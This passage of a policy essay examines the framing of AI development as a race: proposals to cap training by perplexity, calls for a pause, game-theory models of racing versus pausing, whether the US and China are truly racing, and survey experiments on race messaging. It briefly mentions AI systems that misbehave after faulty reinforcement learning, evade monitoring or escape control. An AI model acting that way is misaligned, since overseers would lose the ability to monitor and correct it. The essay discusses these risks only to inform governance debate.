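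The companies would benefit from such an agreement. Infobae points out that, by their own account, they would lose business by slowing down alone but not by slowing down together. But customers may see a cartel when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis joined him the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the four companies, alleging a pact that would hold back product improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing on 22 September, when both released cheaper models.

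Altman and Brockman give no figure for the agreement's limits and don't say who would judge compliance. InfoCom notes that they also don't say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is about equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, that knowledge could make the race more dangerous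 unless an agreement follows.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for doing well at tasks such as writing code, and this can make it much more capable while its perplexity stays the same.

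IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The ability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
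| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also worries that companies might respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

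A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make AI misbehave. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are to using perplexity as the measure, not to having a limit. Pachocki had already conceded some of them, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would add measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants resident outside auditors, and a wait before companies use a new model to develop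 its successor. Amodei has proposed a law that would make this wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. A broader set of measures would be harder to cheat, but rivals would have more to negotiate and check.

### Stopping altogether

The argument for a pause goes one step further:

1. There is a race.
2. It is a race to build systems that nobody knows how to control.
3. Until people learn how, going on is too dangerous, even within limits.
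4. So everyone should stop until then.

People who argue for a stop, unlike those who argue for limits, think continued development is too dangerous even with an agreement. The 2023 open letter called for a stop that could have ended after six months. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence with no fixed end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Some who fear the race object to calling it an arms race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 *Time* article by Katja Grace on the danger of losing control, titled "AI is not an arms race".

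A limit can become a pause in practice. If companies promised not to cross a limit until they could monitor their systems properly, and never learned how, the pause would be permanent.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. That organisation would also have to monitor developers, and its inspectors might have a harder job than those enforcing a ban, because they would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

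Most critics of a pause say that it is unfeasible. They argue that America would fall behind if it stopped and China didn't. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that soon after the 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If the institute is right, each state should race whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced.

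### When would a state choose to pause?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to test that claim. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses puts safety first but can still be the first to build superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the superintelligence, and then both states suffer.

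The 15 per cent is a reasonable assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, though it isn't a direct survey result. In those surveys, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave disasters of this size at least a 10 per cent chance.

The most important quantity is C, which measures how bad it is to lose control. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and losing control is worth −C. If C is 5, the drop from a safe loss to losing control is five times as large as the drop from a safe win to a safe loss.

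A state does better to pause, given that its rival is pausing, if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

If its rival is racing, it does better to pause if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Here s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty.

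Take two equally capable states, so that Q is 0.5, and let the winner take all. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5. The first threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. The thresholds fall if there is more uncertainty or less to win:

| Two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pause even if the rival races, when C is at least |
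|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Both pause if C is above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony. They call the range in between Trust, where each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Diplomacy matters most in this range, because two states that want the same thing can still end up racing because they suspect each other.

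In the model, unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and C is 2. By the same formulas, with low uncertainty and a winner who takes all, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard should race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Critics of a pause worry about this case.

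In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures the extent to which luck, rather than a lead or a skipped precaution, decides which of the two states wins. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doesn't match their formulas, in which one of the states always wins.

Governments act on what they believe the cost of losing control to be, even if they are wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, which would bring a pause closer. But that argument is not part of their model, which treats the cost, C, as an objective quantity that both states face. They leave differing beliefs to future work.

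Their evidence for the rise includes the 2023 letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. The government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since published a plan for winning the race. Public worry may be growing, but the list doesn't show that the people who would decide on a pause fear losing control more than they did before. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for the ban. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the inputs carefully.

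Most people would probably rate human extinction as far more than nine times as bad as the difference between victory and defeat. If so, a government that put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent should pause even if an equally capable rival were racing. Governments that race may think the chance is much lower.

### An illustration with invented numbers

In a simpler example, only the believed probability changes. Two equal states can each race or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other loses and gets −4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 3 on average. If both hold back, each gets 4.

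If AI escapes control, each state ends up with −100 instead of whatever it would otherwise have had. The probability of this is p if both race, p/2 if only one does and zero if neither does. One state's average result is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −4(1 − p/2) − 100(p/2) = −4 − 48p |
| **Race** | 10(1 − p/2) − 100(p/2) = 10 − 55p | 3(1 − p) − 100p = 3 − 103p |

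If the rival holds back, racing is better when 10 − 55p > 4, which means p is below 6/55 (about 0.109). If the rival races, racing is better when 3 − 103p > −4 − 48p, which means p is below 7/55 (about 0.127).

Below 0.109, then, a state should race whatever its rival does. Above 0.127 it should hold back whatever its rival does. In between, it should copy its rival. Three values of p show the change:

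| Believed p | Rival holds back: race or hold back? | Rival races: race or hold back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.25 or 4 | −2.15 or −6.4 | Race |
| 12% | 3.4 or 4 | −9.36 or −9.76 | Copy the rival |
| 20% | −1 or 4 | −17.6 or −13.6 | Hold back |

Two advisers to the same government could agree that their country is in a race, and agree on how good winning would be, how bad losing would be and how bad an AI that nobody controls would be, but still give opposite advice. If one thinks racing has a 5 per cent chance of producing such an AI and the other thinks the chance is 20 per cent, the first might recommend racing and the second holding back. Repeating that there is a race would not help either to persuade the other.

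Even at a 5 per cent risk, each state gets −2.15 on average if both race, compared with 4 if both show restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, so someone who thinks the risk is fairly low might still want an agreement.

The advice also depends on the other numbers. If losing control is worth −1,000 instead of −100, the thresholds fall to about 1.2 and 1.4 per cent. If losing the race is worth −40 instead of −4, the lower threshold stays at 10.9 per cent but the upper one rises to about 45 per cent. In this example, then, greater fear of defeat doesn't make either state more willing to start a race, but it makes both much more willing to join one. Between those thresholds, a false report that the rival is racing could start a race.

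The two states may also disagree about p. If one puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first races and the second holds back. In this simple case of the unilateralist's curse, the cautious state loses the race and still faces half the danger.

The example leaves out verification, which an agreement depends on. Suppose p is 5 per cent and both states have promised to hold back. A state that secretly races expects 7.25 instead of 4. But if its rival finds out in time to race as well, it expects only −2.15. Cheating becomes worse than holding back once the chance of discovery exceeds about 35 per cent, since 7.25 − 9.4 × 0.35 is just under 4. An agreement therefore needs inspections, though they can be imperfect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date of its postponed training run or when it will actually start. Outsiders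 can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures either, according to InfoCom.

The states in the example are also equals, so neither has the lead that Amodei's argument depends on. A state with a large enough lead could hold back for a while and still win. The example has each state choose only once, though real governments can speed up or slow down as they learn more. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but an American president who decided to hold back might still have to persuade several companies that are racing one another.

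## Is AI development in fact a race?

Arguments for speeding up, slowing down and stopping AI development often share the premise that there is a race. For that to be accurate, the competitors must want the same thing. Getting it first must bring a lasting advantage, either because the contest has a finish line or because the leader can keep others from catching up. The competitors must also react to one another.

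Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between people racing and a situation that rewards racing. If chess champions played fiercely in a hall where all the prizes were for checkers, any who wanted a prize would be making a mistake. Companies and governments could likewise be rushing to build AI even though rushing doesn't serve them. Someone who asks the public to accept a serious risk because the country has to win therefore needs to show that hurrying is in the country's interest, not just that others are hurrying.

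### The companies

The leading AI companies share a goal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that their leaders expect AGI or something like it soon, and that most of them advocate racing to it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that around five companies are in the race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), describes the leading companies as being in something close to a zero-sum game because they are competing for market share.

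AI companies also react to one another quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked and redirected their research. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

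The same episode is a reason to doubt that being first brings a lasting advantage. Similarly, Google had earlier developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Customers can switch models easily, and AI products have few network effects, the gains in usefulness that a service such as a social network gets as more people join. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could eventually lock in its lead. So far, though, companies that take the lead have rarely kept it for long.

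### What China wants

It is much less clear that the United States and China share a goal. China's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to a *Foreign Policy* article retold in Russian in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which adds that what these figures measure is unclear. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, thinks they want widespread use of AI that they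 can monitor and steer, though he still calls this a "war for AI supremacy".

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AGI, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less like an endpoint than the English one, so the plan may commit China to less than the English translation suggests.

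The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues instead that AI+ ties the most advanced models to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and that the state is mobilising its institutions, elite labs and companies together. It traces the interest in AGI to the 2017 plan, which named "generalizable" intelligence as a direction for research. If this is right, Beijing's stress on adoption is no evidence against an interest in AGI, because Beijing could want both. But the argument relies on reading AGI into documents that mostly avoid the term, and a government that had made AGI central might have given it more than half a sentence five months later. A government with a secret AGI programme would also say little about it, though, so official texts can't settle the question.

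Spending is also ambiguous evidence of a race. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The gap would look smaller if the comparison used Alibaba, which has announced at least $53 billion. American companies still spend far more overall. But US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so they would probably spend less even if they wanted AGI as badly as OpenAI does.

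Some Chinese companies clearly do want to build human-level AI or beyond. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. By November 2026 there were more exceptions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

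The American government treats Chinese AI companies as serious rivals. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) in September 2026. Anthropic had earlier described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if the accusations are even roughly right, Chinese developers badly want to match the best American models. That is evidence of a race between companies, but little evidence about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. It also supports Arbel and Tokson's view that a lead in AI is hard to keep.

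### What America wants

Talk of a race to AGI implies that Washington has a more settled goal than it does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But the Trump administration is divided. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks has said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Even the word "superintelligence" has become less informative. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that by October 2026 "super intelligence" was the administration's preferred name for AI in general. An official who mentions a race for superintelligence may therefore just mean a race for AI.

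Rendall and colleagues see further signs that America hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China under certain conditions, and AI development is much less secretive than the nuclear arms race was. The chip sales are good evidence that the government isn't single-mindedly racing to AGI. However, if the goal is for the world to run on American technology, selling chips to China could be a way to win.

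On Sacks's definition, the two governments' goals overlap a good deal. China also wants its technology and standards to spread abroad, and it has long aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute", but argues that Americans judge the contest by benchmarks, data centres and timelines to AGI, and rarely by what China emphasises. Both governments want economic and technological influence through AI, but the evidence that both are trying to be first to AGI is weak.

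The United States and China do react to each other, mainly over chips. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. After the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its chips, which Nvidia denied, a University of Technology Sydney commentary in August 2025 predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency (UTS, 2025). China's five-year plan then called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance. In April 2026, according to Zhang (2026), American regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply. The controls gave China a strong reason to pursue self-reliance, but they didn't create that goal, which Trivium China calls a familiar priority.

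### Is there anything lasting to win?

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by Arbel and Tokson, argues that AI development is not a race. The space race had a clear end when Americans landed on the Moon, but AI has no equivalent. Weapons technology has always spread to other countries with the means to build it, and AI should spread faster, because rivals can copy it, hire the researchers or steal models from a company's data centre. A leader that races ahead may even speed up its rivals, as OpenAI did when it released o1. To turn a temporary military lead into a permanent one, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or credibly threaten annihilation, all of which are very far from what people normally mean by winning a race.

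Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and know-how that is hard to write down, while ideas in AI spread through papers and people. America might therefore keep a lead in chip-making for much longer than a lead in AI models.

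One reply is that a short lead could be enough if AI starts to improve itself. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles at a steady rate and that the leader is six months ahead. If each doubling takes a year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If each takes a month, it is 64 times as capable. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, but this doesn't show that a lead of a few months will always be unimportant.

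Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this process, and they expect rivals to catch up once the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that America may not be able to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is decisive at once. It is also unclear whether even a huge lead in AI would disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. The claim that AI has no finish line therefore describes the competition so far well, but it is only a guess about superintelligence.

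Arbel and Tokson also warn that building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe would be "a race toward a brick wall". That is a strong reason not to race, but it doesn't show that nobody is racing.

Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* argues instead that there are at least five races, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. This account fits China's stated aims much better than a single race to AGI does. It also makes "winning" harder to define, because a country could lead in one race and trail in another indefinitely. Few of the races have an obvious end, and someone who wants to suspend ordinary regulation until America wins would have to say which race they mean.

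### What kind of arms race?

An arms race, unlike a track race, doesn't need a finish line. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes three types. In a *latent* arms race, states compete for the resources behind military power, such as chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent. In a *conventional* arms race, they compete over deployable military capabilities. In an *existential* arms race, they present the competition as necessary for the survival of the nation or regime. The thesis argues that AI competition between the United States and China fits all three types but is mainly latent.

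Most of the moves and countermoves in AI competition so far concern chips. The conventional military side looks smaller. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US Department of Defense's budget. CNAS (2021), an American security think tank, compares AI to electricity and argues that it isn't a weapon, although military competition over it carries real risks. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, another think tank, objects that people could count battleships or missiles in earlier arms races, but AI has so many possible measures that someone can choose the ones that support the story they want.

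The thesis's claims about outcomes are more surprising. It associates latent arms races most closely with war, and suggests that existential ones can encourage cooperation. Countries can fight over resources such as chips, even if that competition might seem the mildest of the three, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of war. Cold War history gives some support to the idea that great danger can encourage cooperation. Ferguson, who believes the AI races are real, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union came to the brink of nuclear war in 1962 and later agreed to limit their arsenals. He wants a similar détente over AI.

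The categories overlap, which makes them hard to use for prediction. An arms race is classed as latent or conventional by what the states are acquiring, but as existential by how they see or describe the contest. A government that hoarded chips because it feared for its survival would be in a latent and an existential arms race at once, and the typology would point towards both war and cooperation. The latent category is also very wide. If competing for factories and talent is enough, it includes most industrial rivalry between military powers.

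### Can talk of a race start one?

Some critics accept that there is a danger of a race but think that talk of a race is creating that danger. Their argument starts from the security dilemma, the cycle in which one state arms itself for defence and alarms another, which then does the same.

AI is a good candidate for this problem. A data centre that trains a model to read medical scans can also train one for cyberattacks, and as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The dispute over chips already fits this pattern. Washington can see its export controls as self-protection, while Beijing can see them as an attempt to hold China back. When China responds by developing its own chips, it may think it is only making itself less vulnerable, while Washington sees a rival catching up. Writing from Tsinghua University, Xiao worries in *Beyond the AI Race*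 that mistrust could also make accidents more dangerous, since one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

In these examples, though, governments are reacting to what their rivals do. It is a stronger claim that race talk can set off the same cycle even if the rival isn't racing.

The "missile gap" is the best-known case of a false belief about an arms race. In 1957, according to the *Foreign Policy* article, the US Air Force used estimates of what Soviet factories could produce to forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. American experts concluded that the United States was in a desperate race and pushed for a crash programme to build missiles. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes Daniel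 Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, as saying that American intelligence concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, at a single site, while the United States had about forty.

The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials set aside their objections and kept the true Soviet numbers secret for years. The crash programme wasn't needed to deter a Soviet first strike, and it hastened today's situation, in which a president warned of incoming missiles may have just a few minutes to choose a response.

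The missile gap shows that a mistaken belief can make a country race when it is already ahead. It is weaker evidence that talk can create a rivalry where none existed. The Soviet Union really was hostile and was building missiles, so the Americans were mainly wrong about who was ahead. Their false belief also came from intelligence estimates rather than from a metaphor. Finally, a self-fulfilling race requires the rival to respond, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes only the American side.

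The atomic bomb, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also discusses, is closer to what the critics fear. Many of the scientists who worked on it believed they were racing Nazi Germany, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The American project instead helped a real competitor, the Soviet Union, which stole its secrets and built a bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. The Americans were probably still right to start, given how little they knew about the German programme in 1942, but their experience shows why a country should find out what its rival is doing and keep checking.

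There is good evidence that Americans exaggerate the competition in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. When DeepSeek released R1, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. Qian argues that people who fear losing to China mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. The US Air Force made the second mistake when it took the existence of factories as evidence of missiles.

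There is much less evidence that American talk has made China race. China's documented reactions have been to export controls and other actions, and they aim at self-reliance in chips rather than at AGI. The Chinese participant at the 2025 meeting in Shanghai did complain about the wording of the American Action Plan, but because it was an obstacle to safety rules in China rather than because it made China race. This is also only one person's account. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

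More recent evidence is mixed. Chinese companies talk more about self-improving AI than they used to, which could be a response to American talk, American products or progress in the field. Yet in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, and the two governments have begun talks on AI. Nine years of American race talk have not obviously led Beijing to race for superintelligence. The warning and the talks aren't conclusive, because a government can warn about a technology while racing to build it, as several American companies do.

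The self-fulfilling argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the race isn't real. If race talk helps create a race, as Arbel and Tokson fear, their title becomes less accurate the longer the talk continues. The Chicago thesis avoids this problem by calling the arms-race description a "performative act" that helps produce the competition it describes. The description can then be both a cause of the race and partly true. So far, the actions of both governments explain the competition over chips well enough without a separate effect from race talk. Race talk may still have helped bring about the American actions, but finding out would require looking at the history of particular policies.

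### Other ways to describe it

In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI development as a shared priority for the global good. Xiao uses the phrase "shared challenge", which is meant to include both competition and interdependence. Both phrases draw attention to dangers that neither China nor the United States can handle alone, such as an AI system that escapes control and spreads across borders, but they play down real conflicts of interest. A Chinese company that can't buy the chips it needs and an American company whose model others have copied do share a challenge, but each also wants something at the other's expense.

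The Cambridge essays of June 2026 contain several alternatives. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind them, prefers a comparison with the space race, because its rivals also built a framework of international rules. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her argument that AI has no finish line. But the space race had a clear finish line, the Moon landing, and the Trump administration uses the same comparison to argue that America must win. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* adds that the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace, while AI is likely to affect every part of the economy, so the comparison would hide how much ordinary people have at stake.

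Martha Lane Fox, a British peer and technology entrepreneur, points to aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules and learn from one another's accidents. Her example is a useful reply to the view that safety and progress are always opposed. But it leaves out rivalry between states, and it implies that people can learn from each disaster and carry on. Aviation became safe over decades partly because investigators could study the wreckage after a crash, whereas the worst forms of loss of control, if they are possible, would leave nobody able to try again.

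Coyle would describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and ask how each country can secure the parts of the supply chain it depends on. This description suits countries such as Britain and Vietnam, which in the arms-race metaphor can only choose a side. Chinese officials describe AI in a similar way. But electricity doesn't pursue goals or evade monitoring, so the comparison hardly accounts for loss of control. Coyle also dismisses talk of superintelligence next year as "fanciful".

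Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, stay closer to the original wording with the term "geopolitical innovation race". They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and found that governments present AI more often as a key economic technology than as a weapon, and that they waver between seeing the contest as zero-sum and expecting everyone to gain. The term is probably the most accurate of these descriptions of what governments are doing, since it covers economic motives, status and security, and allows for cooperation. But it is long, so journalists would soon shorten it to "race", and it doesn't indicate that AI might be dangerous.

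Grace's own analogy is a "Trojan horse race", in which several cities hurry to drag huge wooden horses through their gates. Each fears that its enemies will get one first, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The analogy conveys both the competition and the danger, including the possibility that being first might be a disaster for the winner. But it obscures the fact that developers can test an AI system, limit what it can reach and release it in stages, whereas the Trojans could only decide whether to open the gate.

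## Do the words change what the public believes and wants?

Experiments give limited support to the idea that talk of a race or of losing control changes minds, which people who object to such talk usually assume. Arguments about war, foreign rivals or catastrophe can shift some opinions modestly, but in the best test of wording alone, rewriting a text while keeping its content made little immediate difference. None of the experiments below compares "AI race" or "loss of control" with a neutral phrase, so their evidence about these phrases is only indirect.

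### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describe an experiment with 2,000 American adults, whom they divided at random into four groups of about 500. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. A control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one further message:

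- *Nationalist:* America should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national security official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- *War risk:* The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they don't fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk warned that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
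- *Common humanity:* This message had the same opening as the war-risk message, but ended with Stephen Hawking, who warned of disaster and added that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Participants then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. *Appendix B* of the report gives the full answers. The table shows average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), leaving out people who said "don't know".

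| Message | More military AI: agree | Average score | Cooperate with China: agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. It lowered the average score for agreement with military investment from 0.62 in the control group to 0.43, about a fifth of the way from one answer to the next. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe report that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", which is probably a relative fall in the average score. The scores above give a relative fall of about 31 per cent, so they probably calculated it slightly differently.

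Even this effect may be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1 time in 60. But three messages were each compared with the control group on two statements, and the probability that at least one of those six comparisons would show such a large gap by chance is nearer 1 in 10. Oddly, the common-humanity message, which opens with the same warning, left support for military AI almost unchanged. Perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, or perhaps the war-risk result is a fluke.

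The nationalist message didn't increase support for military AI. This seems to be evidence against the fear that race talk makes people want to race, but it is limited because all four groups, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning. If that news makes people more supportive of military AI, it did so in every group, and comparing the groups can't reveal it. The experiment therefore shows how further arguments affect people who have already heard that there is an arms race, but not how the phrase "arms race" itself affects them.

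The study suggests that people can hear about an arms race and still want cooperation. On average, participants weakly agreed with building more military AI and also with cooperating with the rival country. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. Even in the war-risk group, the correlation was only −0.12, according to *Appendix C*. Many Americans evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions.

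### The fear of falling behind

Warnings about a foreign rival may have more effect when people haven't already heard one. Brutger and Pond (2025), in *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, tested such a warning on a different subject, antitrust laws, which stop companies from forming monopolies or fixing prices. They surveyed 2,843 Americans in the summer of 2020. Everyone in the main comparison read what antitrust laws do and that the government often enforces them against large American companies. Some also read a sentence saying that some people think these laws limit the size of American companies and put them "at a disadvantage relative to foreign companies".

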